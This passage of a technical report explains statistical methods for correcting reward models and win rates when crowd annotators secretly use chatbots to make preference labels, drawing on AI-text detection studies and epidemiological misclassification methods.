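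The "clean" labels were not human judgments either. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that the method can withstand random reversals of machine preferences.

### A preference for longer answers

Suppose that people are indifferent to length, so they choose the longer of two answers 50% of the time, and that the annotators' chatbot chooses it 70% of the time. With π at 30%, the recorded labels favor the longer answer in

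0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%

of comparisons. The reward model learns a length bonus of 0.24 points that people would not give. The bonus is small, but if a developer uses best-of-N selection and the candidates are otherwise equally good, the longest one wins every time.

An owner might try a random-flip correction with ε at 10%, which would be the right error rate if the chatbot disagreed with people on a third of comparisons. The corrected share is (0.56 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 57.5%, which is further from the truth than the raw 56%. Random flips pull every preference toward 50%, so the correction pushes it away from 50%, but here the chatbot had already pushed it in that direction. Subtracting the machine's share, as for a win rate, gives the right answer:

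(0.56 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7 = (0.56 − 0.21) / 0.7 = 50%

Reliability weights may not help much either. They begin with an ordinary DPO fit, and Luo and colleagues' guarantees require that fit to point in roughly the right direction. Labels that follow the chatbot's taste influence this first fit, so some human labels may look wrong by comparison. Luo and colleagues simulated a related problem by making flips depend on a feature unrelated to people's true preferences. The average error in direction was 0.591 radians for ordinary DPO, 0.566 with reliability weights and 0.153 with the correct labels. The weights did better than the other methods but removed only about 6% of the avoidable error.

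Filtering has a similar weakness. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in several public data sets with a reward model and found that the scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. They used these scores, among other criteria, to build a smaller data set that gave better benchmark results. But if the owner of a contaminated data set kept only the labels that matched a model that always favored the longer answer, the filter would remove half the human labels and only 30% of the machine-made ones. The contamination rate would rise from 30% to 37.5%, and every remaining label would favor the longer answer.

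### The mixture likelihood

A correction for machine-made labels needs separate scores for people and for the chatbot. Let Δr_H be the difference between A's and B's scores according to people, and Δr_M the difference according to the chatbot. The chance that the recorded label favors A is then

(1 − π)σ(Δr_H) + πσ(Δr_M).

This is the mixture likelihood. It looks like Copas's formula, but the second term depends on the chatbot's preferences and not on the reverse of people's. Fitting it would work as follows:

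1. The owner runs the chatbot on the same comparisons to get reference machine labels.
2. The owner trains a reward model on those labels, which gives r_M.
3. With r_M and π fixed, the owner trains a second network, r_H, to maximize the mixture likelihood of the recorded labels.
4. The owner discards r_M and uses r_H to score answers.

The recorded labels alone can't replace the reference labels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference on each comparison. An even split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half of the people firmly prefer each answer, or that everyone would have called it a tie. By the same reasoning, the 56% in the length example is compatible with many combinations of contamination and human taste, even if the owner knows that the chatbot picks the longer answer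 70% of the time:

| Assumed π | Implied human preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54.4% |
| 20% | 52.5% |
| 30% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 46.7% |

The estimate of π therefore has to come from a detector or a validation study.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies two types of user, each with their own Bradley-Terry scores for the same items. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), choices alone are enough to recover both sets of scores, apart from exceptional cases, if there are at least five items and users compare every pair. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the full range of annotator types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. The two results concern different problems, since the first assumes exactly two types. Preference data also rarely contain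 repeated comparisons among a fixed set of items. Even where both sets of scores can be recovered, there is no mathematical way to tell which set belongs to people.

Knowing which labels come from the same annotator helps more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairs of labels from the same person make it possible to estimate how much preferences vary, which standard methods can't estimate from anonymous data. If some annotators in the length example always copied the chatbot, each would choose the longer answer about 70 times in 100, while an honest annotator would do so about 50 times, give or take five. The likelihood can therefore assign a probability of copying to each annotator instead of each label. An honest person who likes long answers would still look like a copier, so the owner needs to compare each annotator's choices with the chatbot's particular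 choices, as in the worker scores described earlier.

Two other ideas help less with secret AI use. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover an average preference that choices alone do not identify. Its model assumes all annotators are equally cautious, and the time an annotator spends waiting for a chatbot is weak evidence of their preferences. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits several reward functions to a mixture of crowdsourced and AI-generated labels. It chooses among them based on what is being judged rather than who judged it, so it does not isolate a human reward.

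### When the reference model or π is wrong

The correction depends on how closely the reference model's choices match those of the chatbot the annotators used. If the reference model picks the longer answer 60% of the time when the annotators' chatbot picks it 70% of the time, the corrected human share is 54.3%, and much of the length bonus remains. If the reference model picks it 80% of the time, the share is 45.7%, and the reward model will penalize length. A reference model may also match the annotators' chatbot on length but differ from it on tone or formatting. A check of the overall win rate could miss this, because errors in the individual scores may cancel out in the total.

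Errors can also drive scores to extremes. Suppose the reference model prefers a certain kind of answer 95% of the time, but the recorded labels favor it only 25% of the time. With π at 30%, machine-made labels favoring it should make up 28.5% of the total, which is already more than the 25% recorded. The human share can't be negative, so training will push r_H for these answers as low as it can.

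AI use may also vary with the question. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of technical and casual questions, and annotators use AI for half of the technical ones and a tenth of the casual ones. The average is still 30%, but the longer answer now wins 60% of the technical comparisons and 52% of the casual ones. Correcting both with π at 30% gives estimates that humans prefer the longer answer in 55.7% of technical comparisons and 44.3% of casual ones. The reward model would learn that people want longer technical answers and shorter casual ones, although people are indifferent to length in both. The two errors cancel in the overall average, which is exactly 50%.

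Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem, in which users' expertise affects both the questions they ask and the answers they prefer. They propose adjusting for the hidden factor, which here would mean estimating π separately for each type of question. They warn that no adjustment can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, such as length and technical detail.

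### Weighting labels by their chance of being human

An owner can also fit the mixture likelihood by weighting. For each label, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person made it:

P(human) = (1 − π)p_H / [(1 − π)p_H + πp_M],

where p_H and p_M are the chances that a person and the chatbot would have made the recorded choice. The owner weights each label by this probability, retrains r_H, recalculates the weights and repeats until they settle, as in the EM algorithm. In the length example, labels for the longer answer end up with a weight of 0.625 and labels for the shorter one with 0.795. The weighted share of longer answers is then 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35), or 50%.

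If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same comparison, any label that differed from a correct reference label would have to be human. But a reward model trained only on those labels would learn to favor the responses the chatbot rejects, because a person disagreed with the chatbot in every case.

Weighting labels by the detector's flags alone is simpler but does not remove the bias. In the invented data set, a flagged label has a 16% chance of being human and an unflagged one has an 85% chance. Weighting by these probabilities lowers the effective contamination rate from 30% to 19%, while deleting the flagged labels lowers it to 15%. In the length example, the longer answer would still be preferred in 53.7% of the weighted labels.

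Negative weights would solve this in principle. They extend the win-rate correction that doesn't use reference labels to the training loss. The owner gives each unflagged label a weight of 0.6 and each flagged label a weight of −0.4. The machine-made labels then cancel out on average, so the weighted loss is proportional to the loss on the human labels alone.

The choice of chatbot the annotators used matters only because it may affect the detector's sensitivity. The detector must be equally likely to flag a machine-made label regardless of what the two answers contain and which one won. Its chance of flagging a human label must not depend on these things either. Because flagged comparisons can have negative weights, a large network could reduce the loss without limit by memorizing them and scoring their chosen answers ever lower, so training would need a cap on the scores or an early stop.

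Epidemiologists also use weights to correct for misclassified outcomes. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* extends one such approach, which estimates the error rates from a validation subsample. The extended method reduced bias in simulations, but the simulations estimated an odds ratio rather than a neural network's scores.

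### Filling in the human labels

A validation subsample can also be used to predict the missing human labels. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) describes the use of validation data to adjust regression estimates as common in many fields. With multiple imputation, the procedure for preference labels would be:

1. People judge a random subsample of the comparisons again without AI.
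2. On that subsample, the owner fits a model that predicts the new label from the recorded label, the features of the answers and any other evidence, such as the detector's flag.
3. The owner uses this model to draw a human label at random for every other comparison.
4. The owner trains a reward model on the completed data.
5. The owner repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, resampling the validated comparisons each time, and averages the scores.

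The differences between the resulting reward models indicate how much uncertainty comes from the missing labels.

Regression calibration takes less computation because the owner trains only once. It replaces each recorded label with the predicted probability of the human label. In the length example, suppose that the new judgments recover the target labels and that the chatbot's choice is unrelated to what the annotator would have chosen. The probability that a person would choose the longer answer is then 81% where the recorded choice is the longer answer and 10% where it is the shorter one. Over the whole data set, these probabilities average 50%.

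The prediction model must include every feature on which people and the chatbot differ. In this example, 85% of the recorded labels match the target label. If the owner applied that rate to every label regardless of answer length, the corrected data would still favor the longer answer 54.2% of the time. But 400 validated comparisons are too few to estimate the effects of many features, so the owner has to guess which ones matter.

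Neither method requires knowing which chatbot the annotators used. If the owner includes reference labels from the wrong chatbot, those labels only predict less well. But the validated comparisons must be exchangeable with the rest, a condition Goldstein and colleagues also set for their hepatitis C records. If annotators change chatbots after the validation, the owner has to validate again.

Showing annotators their earlier choices and asking whether they stand by them would save money, but an experiment in Wu's paper suggests that this check would be unreliable. Fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of AI answers, and Wu sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 cases, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Annotators might endorse a chatbot's choice just as readily.

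### Correcting the training loss directly

The difference estimator for a win rate also has a counterpart in training. It avoids a prediction model by measuring the error in the loss itself:

corrected loss = average loss on all recorded labels + average over the validated comparisons of (loss on the human label − loss on the recorded label)

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* that this loss is unbiased if people label a random subset of the data, however poor the machine labels are. They used it to train image generators on a mixture of human labels and labels from AI models that can interpret images. It gave better results than ordinary DPO with the same number of human labels, and nearly matched training on human labels alone while using a quarter as many of them.

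This is more encouraging than the results for win rates, where human labels alone often did best. A preference model must estimate far more than one average, so extra labels may help it more, even if they are imperfect.

The corrected loss can be very noisy when the validated subset is small. Pham and colleagues show that using it is equivalent to changing the training target for each validated comparison. An ordinary target is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. With 400 validated comparisons out of 10,000, a label that changes from B to A gets a target of 25, and one that changes from A to B gets −24. If honest people disagree on 35% of comparisons, about 140 of the 400 would have these extreme targets even without AI use.

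*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loss on language models. The loss also reweights the validated comparisons if their answers come from a different source. In one task, a small AI judge, deliberately biased toward longer summaries, compared pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for 20% of the comparisons and also judged the results. The correction raised the win rate against reference summaries from 71.8% to 74.6%, while training on clean labels throughout gave 81.6%. With only 5% clean labels, the win rate rose from 67.1% to 69.5% according to Haiku, but only from 69.5% to 69.9% according to an independent GPT judge, which is within the margin of error.

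Like the difference estimator for a win rate, this loss could be used unchanged on secretly machine-made labels.

### What has been tested

There seems to be no published test of any of these corrections on reward models trained with undetected machine-made labels. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of error:

| Correction | What it needs to recover the human reward | If annotators used another AI | Tested on |
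|---|---|---|---|
| Single flip rate | Errors unrelated to the answers | Still fails if that AI has consistent tastes | Random flips |
| Reliability weights | Mostly correct labels and a good first fit | Depends on how far that AI's taste shifts the first fit | Random and feature-dependent flips |
| Mixture likelihood | The right π and r_M | The human scores absorb the difference | Proposal only |
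| Negative weights for flagged labels | The right sensitivity, and flags unrelated to the answers | The sensitivity may be wrong | Proposal only |
| Imputation or regression calibration | A random validation sample and the right features | Still works if validation covers the same data | Proposal only for reward models |
| Corrected training loss | A random validation sample | Still works if validation covers the same data | Openly machine-made labels |

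The corrections would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could take human labels collected before chatbots were common, replace 30% of them with a chatbot's choices and train a reward model with each correction. Comparing these models with one trained on the original labels would show how much of the chatbot's influence each correction removes. Repeating the test with reference labels from a different chatbot would show how much worse the mixture correction performs when the two chatbots don't match.

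## Testing whether the assumptions hold

Subtracting the machine's votes gave the right win rate in the invented data set because every assumption behind the subtraction was true there. With real data, annotators may use AI on some comparisons more than others, the detector's error rates may have changed since the owner measured them, and the reference model may not behave like the chatbot that annotators used. Overall totals rarely reveal these problems, but some detailed checks can.

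### When annotators save AI for the hard comparisons

Suppose that half of the 10,000 comparisons are easy and half are hard, and that annotators use AI for 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made labels | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Win rate if people made every label | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Machine win rate | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Observed win rate | 60.4% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
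| Labels flagged | 10.5% | 32.5% | 21.5% |

Applying the subtraction to the whole data set gives (0.572 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.7, or 54.3%. This is the win rate among the 7,000 labels that people made. Hard comparisons make up half of the data set but only 36% of those labels. Correcting each half separately gives 60% and 44%, and their average is the true 52%.

The overall contamination rate and flagged share are the same as in the original example, so the owner could not detect the problem from either one. The owner can check for it by comparing flagged shares across types of comparison. Here the difference between 10.5% and 32.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

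The owner needs a measure of difficulty that AI use has not affected, which rules out the time annotators took. Disagreement among several AI models is one candidate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowdworkers labeled the texts on which language models had agreed most and least, and the workers also disagreed more on the texts where the models had disagreed. But a rough measure that sorted 80% of the comparisons correctly into easy and hard halves would remove only a third of the error, because correcting each half separately would give an estimate of 53.5%.

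### Recall bias in a study of night shifts

Epidemiologists call errors like these differential misclassification, because their frequency depends on the quantity being studied or on something related to it. In the example, recorded labels differ from target labels mainly on hard comparisons, where people also like A less. For studies of what causes a disease, *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines errors about people's past exposure as differential if sensitivity or specificity differs between those with and without the disease, and as nondifferential otherwise.

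Recall bias is a familiar cause, since people who fall ill may think harder about their past exposures. *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women* (Vestergaard, Haug and colleagues, 2024) compared Danish hospital employees' reports of past night work with payroll records. The study included 225 women with breast cancer and 1,800 matched women without it.

| | With breast cancer | Without |
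|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (night workers who reported night work) | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Specificity (other women who reported none) | 82.6% | 83.7% |

Vestergaard and colleagues applied these rates to a hypothetical study of 12,000 women, in which those who reported night work had 12% higher odds of breast cancer. The correction lowered this difference to 5%.

Assuming equal error rates would have reversed the direction of the correction. Using the pooled rates for both groups gives an odds ratio of about 1.29, because nondifferential errors make a real difference look smaller. But the data do not clearly show that the rates differ. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −4.8 to 16.0 percentage points. The difference in specificity is about one point, but it matters roughly as much as the difference in sensitivity because it applies to women who never worked nights,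 who are the large majority.

Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, objected that the correction treats the error rates as exactly known. The sensitivity for women with breast cancer came from only 58 night workers. A Bayesian model that allowed for this uncertainty gave an odds ratio of 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.71, and probabilistic bias analysis, a simulation method, gave 1.00, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.31. Burstyn and Luta also found that the published interval, 0.95 to 1.16, was narrow partly because of rounding. Without the rounding, the same spreadsheet gives 0.88 to 1.27.

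A detector of machine-made labels can have differential errors too. Annotators may write notes on hard comparisons in another program and paste them in, which would cause more false alarms on those comparisons. If AI use were 30% on both the easy and hard halves of the data, but specificity were 98% on the easy half and 92% on the hard half, an owner who used 95% for both would estimate π at 26% on the easy half and 34% on the hard half, and would then correct for a difference that does not exist.

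*Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* recommends combining the validation samples if the error rates look similar. The night-shift data show that this is risky with small samples, because rates that look similar can still differ enough to change the conclusion. Measuring the rates separately is safer but less precise. With 100 known machine-made labels and 200 known human ones for each half, the standard error of the corrected win rate would be about 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the pooled correction. The loss of precision is worth accepting if measuring separately removes an error of 2.3 points.

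### When a detector's error rates change

Applying error rates from one setting to another requires an assumption that epidemiologists call transportability. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* considers this assumption plausible when the validation sample is drawn at random from the same study. *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status* suggests a new validation study when researchers move an algorithm to another institution or type of database.

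AI detectors can be much less accurate in a new setting. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They set their main detector, an open model from Pangram, to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text online, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A more accurate commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, so the open model's flags were almost certainly errors. Correcting for detector error using the 1% rate and the model's 72.5% sensitivity on English test texts would have produced an estimate that AI wrote 38% of the old bilingual pages.

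Much smaller errors in specificity can matter too. Endo, Funk and Kucharski (2020) calculated in *Bias correction methods for test-negative designs in the presence of misclassification* that treating a test with 97% specificity as perfect can bias an estimate of vaccine effectiveness by up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

A detector's sensitivity tends to fall when new AI models appear. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram's commercial detector on scientific abstracts written by GPT 5.4, shortly after the model's release in March 2026. The detector recognized only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. An update released by May greatly improved the result. Pangram had reported 99.5% sensitivity for GPT 5.4, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length and prompts may explain the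 gap. Detectors of AI-generated images have declined more gradually. In *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), one detector's sensitivity fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, while false positive rates stayed fairly stable across the detectors tested. However, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found that detectors trained on one GPT model often worked well on others.

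If the hypothetical detector's sensitivity fell from 60% to 30%, it would flag 12.5% of labels, and an owner still using the old value would estimate π at 14% instead of 30%. Annotators would appear to have cut their AI use by about half. Visokay and colleagues could distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in AI use only by assuming in advance that sensitivity had probably not changed much.

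Annotators can also learn to hide AI use. Ren and colleagues had an AI coding agent refine a rewriting prompt until the detection rate of Pangram's detector fell from 96% to 27%. They propose retraining a detector on each batch before examining it. They train it to accept texts known to be human while accepting as little as possible of the new batch. This detector caught 93% of the rewritten abstracts because AI texts in one batch tend to resemble each other. Using this method on feedback data would require written comments, and the people in the new batch would have to write like those in the known sample.

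Error rates also vary between groups of writers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native English speakers more often than those by native speakers. Their own detector, which uses behavior such as variation in answer length, showed no such bias in their largest survey, where it flagged 0.6% of non-native speakers and 2.4% of native speakers. An owner therefore has to measure the bias of the detector they use. If the groups also prefer different answers, unequal false alarm rates will distort the corrected win rate.

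The survey study by Wang and colleagues also shows that a detector that works well on one kind of AI use can work poorly on another. The existing detectors they tested had not been trained on survey answers. The best ones did well on answers that a chatbot wrote in full and poorly on agents imitating a particular respondent. Answers that a chatbot had only polished fell in between, with best AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.74. RADAR, the only detector trained on labeled human and AI text, scored 0.25 on fully generated answers to a survey of PhD students, so it usually ranked the human answers as more likely to be AI. Reversing its verdicts would not reliably fix this, because it scored 0.62 on a mental health survey.

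Tuning a detector on similar data did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues chose the best combination of behavioral signs on two surveys and tested it on the third. The average AUROC fell from 0.82 on the surveys used for tuning to 0.67 on the new one. Four signs chosen in advance averaged 0.75.

### When annotators only take advice

Subtraction with reference labels needs a reference model that favors A as often as the annotators' machine-made labels do. The detector's flags provide a check, because they give a separate estimate of the machine win rate:

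θ_M = [share of all labels that are flagged votes for A − (1 − Sp) × p] / [q − (1 − Sp)]

In the original data set, the estimated share of machine-generated labels that prefer A is (0.1334 − 0.05 × 0.556) / (0.215 − 0.05), or 64%. The formula does not use the detector's sensitivity, but it assumes that, among labels from the same source, the detector flags votes for A and votes for B equally often. With 400 known human labels to measure specificity, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If the reference model preferred A only 55% of the time, the nine-point gap would clearly indicate a problem.

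The same check can reveal that annotators sometimes overrule the chatbot. Suppose again that the 3,000 AI users' labels are assisted judgments that favor A 58% of the time, while the chatbot favors A 64% of the time. The estimate from the flags is then 58%, and using it in the subtraction gives the correct human win rate of 52%. The owner could not tell from the estimate alone whether annotators had overruled this chatbot or copied a different one. Running several likely chatbots, or looking at labels from annotators who admit using AI, could help distinguish these cases.

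Partial assistance also makes π ambiguous. In this example, the win rate among assisted labels is halfway between the human and machine win rates, so 3,000 assisted labels change the result as much as 1,500 copied labels would. Although 30% of the labels involved some AI use, the subtraction is correct only with π set to 15% if it uses the chatbot's own win rate.

To find that effective rate, the owner could run an experiment that measures how much a chatbot's advice changes people's answers. Schroeder and colleagues studied something similar when they looked at how often crowdworkers took a language model's suggestions in a tagging task. But annotators who choose to ask a chatbot may give its advice more or less weight than people who are shown it without asking.

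A detector may measure neither the total nor the effective rate. Visokay and colleagues' two main detectors caught nearly the same share of fully AI-generated English text, 72% and 73%, but they caught 94% and 34% of texts that people had co-written with a language model. If annotators fully delegated 20% of labels and left AI-generated comments on them, and took advice on another 20% and left co-written comments, these detectors would give estimates of 46% and 29%, ignoring false alarms. Neither estimate matches the 20% of labels that were fully delegated or the 40% that involved any AI use.

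### Checks that can refute a correction

Labels collected before chatbots were common should give an estimate of π near zero. With 2,000 such labels and the usual 400 known human ones, the invented detector's estimate should be within about four percentage points of zero. An estimate of 9% would suggest that the specificity is really about 90%. Visokay and colleagues used old web pages in this way to show that a 1% false alarm rate was wrong. Even after they used those pages to correct their estimates, their figure for AI prevalence in 2019 was as high as 4.9% for one group of websites.

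Passing this check is less reassuring if people's writing has changed since. Ren and colleagues simulated this by training an estimator on human-written abstracts from 2010 and applying it to later human-written ones. It classified 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 as AI-generated. Owners with old labels from several years can test for a similar trend. They also need some recent human labels made under supervision.

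Planting machine-made labels in an old human data set tests both error rates. The owner replaces a known share of the labels and runs the whole correction. If the owner assumes a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, these are the expected estimates:

| Planted share | Both rates right | Specificity really 90% | Sensitivity really 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
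| 30% | 30% | 36% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 23% |

If the estimated share of machine-generated labels is above zero when none have been planted, the assumed specificity is probably wrong. An estimate that rises too slowly as more are planted suggests an error in the assumed sensitivity. The corrected win rate should also match the win rate before planting. Wang and colleagues ran a related test in which they varied the share of respondents who used AI from 5% to 50%. Their detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.74 throughout, but the share of AI users among the ten most suspicious respondents rose from 29% to 67%.

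Estimators that rely on different assumptions should agree if those assumptions hold. On the English test sets that Visokay and colleagues used to estimate sensitivity, their second detector, Binoculars, caught between 36% and 73% of texts with AI involvement, and it wrongly flagged only 3% of old pages in English. Those figures imply a Youden's J of at least 0.33. But when the researchers fitted a model to both detectors' flags on real web pages, the estimated J for Binoculars was close to zero, so its flags carried almost no information there. The test results therefore cannot be applied directly to web pages, though the conflict does not show whether the test texts or the model's other assumptions were at fault. Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence, since they may make the same mistakes.

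The owner can also compare the result of the subtraction with the win rate in a fresh supervised sample. This is the broadest check, but it is not sensitive. When annotators use AI mostly on hard comparisons, the pooled correction is off by 2.3 points. The win rate from 400 new labels has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a significance test at the 5% level would detect that error only about one time in seven.

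Results should also be stable across annotators and dates. If the owner assigns comparisons at random, the corrected win rate should be about the same for annotators with high and low estimated AI use. A sudden fall in estimated π just after the release of a new chatbot probably means that the detector misses the new model's output, especially if annotators' pay, instructions and tasks have not changed. Without random assignment, checks across annotators or dates may mislead, because annotators with harder tasks may have more reason to use AI.

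### Failures that the checks miss

A stable estimate can be misleading. If AI use rose from 30% to 45% while the detector's sensitivity fell from 60% to 42%, the flagged share would stay at about 21.5% and the estimated contamination rate at about 30%. Fresh planted labels would reveal the change only if the owner knew how annotators were now using AI.

AI use that leaves no trace is even harder to find. Suppose that annotators ask a chatbot on their phones about another 1,000 comparisons, and that the detector treats the resulting labels as human. The true π is then 40%, but the estimate stays at 30%, so the corrected win rate is 53.7% instead of 52%. Tests with old batches and planted labels would both give the expected results. A supervised sample could reveal the error, but only if it were very large and the annotators worked without their phones.

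No experiment can show what annotators who used AI would have done on those same occasions without it, so the owner cannot rule out that they would have clicked at random. Having them judge the comparisons again under supervision would not settle the matter, because people who would otherwise click at random may judge carefully when they know someone is watching.

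## Sensitivity analysis when contamination cannot be measured

Sometimes an owner has no way to estimate the contamination rate π. The vendor may have kept no keystroke logs, or the annotators may have left before anyone thought to check. The owner can still work out how the result would change over a range of values of π. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a detector's sensitivity. The simplest version needs only an upper limit on π.

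### Bounds that assume very little

Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995) showed that researchers can often bound a quantity even when data errors prevent them from estimating it. In the paper's model, each record is either the true value or something else, and nobody knows which, as in a data set that mixes target labels with machine-made ones.

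Suppose first that AI use is unrelated to the target label, so that the 7,000 human labels in the invented data set are representative. A has 5,560 recorded votes. If the machine cast all 3,000 of its votes for A, people cast the other 2,560, and the human win rate is 2,560 / 7,000, or 37%. If the machine cast every vote for B, the human win rate is 5,560 / 7,000, or 79%. In general,

(p − π) / (1 − π) ≤ human win rate ≤ p / (1 − π).

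If AI use may be related to the target label, the 3,000 missing human choices could be completely different from the other 7,000. In the worst case for A, the machine chose A every time and the annotators would have chosen B every time, which leaves A with 2,560 votes out of 10,000. In the best case, the reverse happened and A should have 8,560. The bounds are then

p − π ≤ target win rate ≤ p + π,

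or 26% to 86%. Both sets of bounds stop at 0 and 100%. They also hold if the owner knows only that π is at most 30%, because a smaller π gives a narrower range.

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, applied these bounds to US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in missing incomes for households that did not answer fully, which were at most 12.1% of the total. In the combined data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, so the share was between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that answered fully, and between 39.4% and 63.6% among all households.

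Ranges like these are uncomfortably wide, and collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow them. But Horowitz and Manski argue that a single figure is not much use without a limit on the error rate, because readers can't tell how far off it might be. For the invented win rate, both ranges run from 0 to 100% once π reaches 55.6%.

### How much contamination would reverse the result

The bounds also show how much contamination it would take to cast doubt on A's lead. Setting the lower bound to 50% gives a tipping point:

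- If AI use is unrelated to the target label, A must be ahead as long as π is below 2p − 1, or 11.2%.
- If it may be related, A must be ahead as long as π is below p − 0.5, or 5.6%.

To allow for sampling error, the owner can replace p with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 54.6%. The tipping points then fall to about 9% and 5%.

A tipping point is useful because the owner can judge whether π is likely to be above or below it without estimating π exactly. Cornfield and colleagues had earlier used similar reasoning when critics suggested that a genetic factor might explain why smokers got lung cancer. They calculated how strong such a factor would have to be. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) reports that it would have to be at least as strong as the association it was supposed to explain.

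Some results need no further analysis. If the observed win rate were 85% and π were at most 30%, A would have at least 55% of the target labels even in the worst case. With a win rate of 55.6%, the owner needs more information or stronger assumptions.

### What the chatbot's preferences add

The bounds allow for a chatbot that always picks A, which is unrealistic. An owner who has reference machine labels can use the chatbot's actual win rate, θ_M. If AI use is unrelated to the target label, A's lead disappears when

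π = (p − 0.5) / (θ_M − 0.5).

| How often the chatbot picks A | π at which A's lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 70% | 28% |
| 64% | 40% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 55.6% or less | Never |

With a θ_M of 64%, the conclusion that A is ahead holds at any contamination rate up to 40%. An owner who doesn't know which chatbot the annotators used can collect reference labels from several likely candidates. If these pick A between 55% and 70% of the time, the human win rate at a π of 30% is between 49.4% and 55.9%, compared with 37% to 79% without the reference labels.

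Knowing θ_M helps less if AI use may be related to the target label. If θ_M is 64%, people cast 3,640 of the votes for A, as before, but the 3,000 missing human choices could all favor A or all favor B. The target win rate is therefore between 36.4% and 66.4%, a range half as wide as the original. To keep its lead, A would need more than 1,360 of the 3,000 missing choices, or about 45%. If the annotators would otherwise have clicked at random, A would get about half of them and stay ahead. If they used AI only on hard comparisons where people prefer A 44% of the time, B would be slightly ahead.

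The owner can also assume a limit on how often the chatbot's choices differ from the annotators' own. If they differ on at most 30% of the comparisons where annotators used AI, then at most 9% of all labels are wrong, and the target win rate is within nine percentage points of 55.6%.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

Bounds treat an extreme value as seriously as a likely one. In probabilistic bias analysis, the owner instead gives each unknown quantity a distribution that reflects how plausible its different values are. For a win rate, the procedure is as follows:

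1. Choose distributions for π and θ_M.
2. Draw one value from each.
3. Put the two values into the formula that subtracts the machine's votes.
4. Add a random error to the result, as large as sampling error would typically be.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. Report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of results, called the simulation interval.

An owner with a detector of uncertain accuracy can draw its sensitivity and specificity instead, and calculate π from the flagged share each time.

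Suppose the owner of the invented data set thinks π is most likely 30% and certainly between 10% and 50%. The owner can express this with a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from 10% to a peak at 30% and then falls linearly to 50%. For θ_M, the owner chooses a bell curve centered on 64% with a standard deviation of three points. One draw might give a π of 22% and a θ_M of 67%. The corrected win rate is then (0.556 − 0.22 × 0.67) / 0.78, or 52.4%, and adding a random sampling error of −0.5 points makes it 51.9%.

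The middle row of this table gives the result of many such draws. The other rows use the same labels and the same distribution for θ_M, but a different one for π:

| Range of π (most likely value) | Median win rate | 95% simulation interval | Draws with A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% (10%) | 54.7% | 53% to 56% | Nearly all |
| 10% to 50% (30%) | 52.2% | 47% to 55% | 82% |
| 30% to 70% (50%) | 47.4% | 36% to 54% | 25% |

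Shifting the distribution for π is enough to change the likely winner. The 82% probability that A is ahead, in the middle row, therefore holds only for someone who accepts the owner's distributions. Most of the simulation interval's width also comes from those distributions, so although it looks like a confidence interval, it would be almost as wide with a million labels.

Lash and colleagues also recommend examining each source of error separately. In the middle scenario, A is ahead in 86% of draws when θ_M is fixed at 64% and π varies, and in 91% when π is fixed at 30% and θ_M varies. Better information about π would therefore help the owner slightly more than better information about the chatbot.

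### Choosing the distributions

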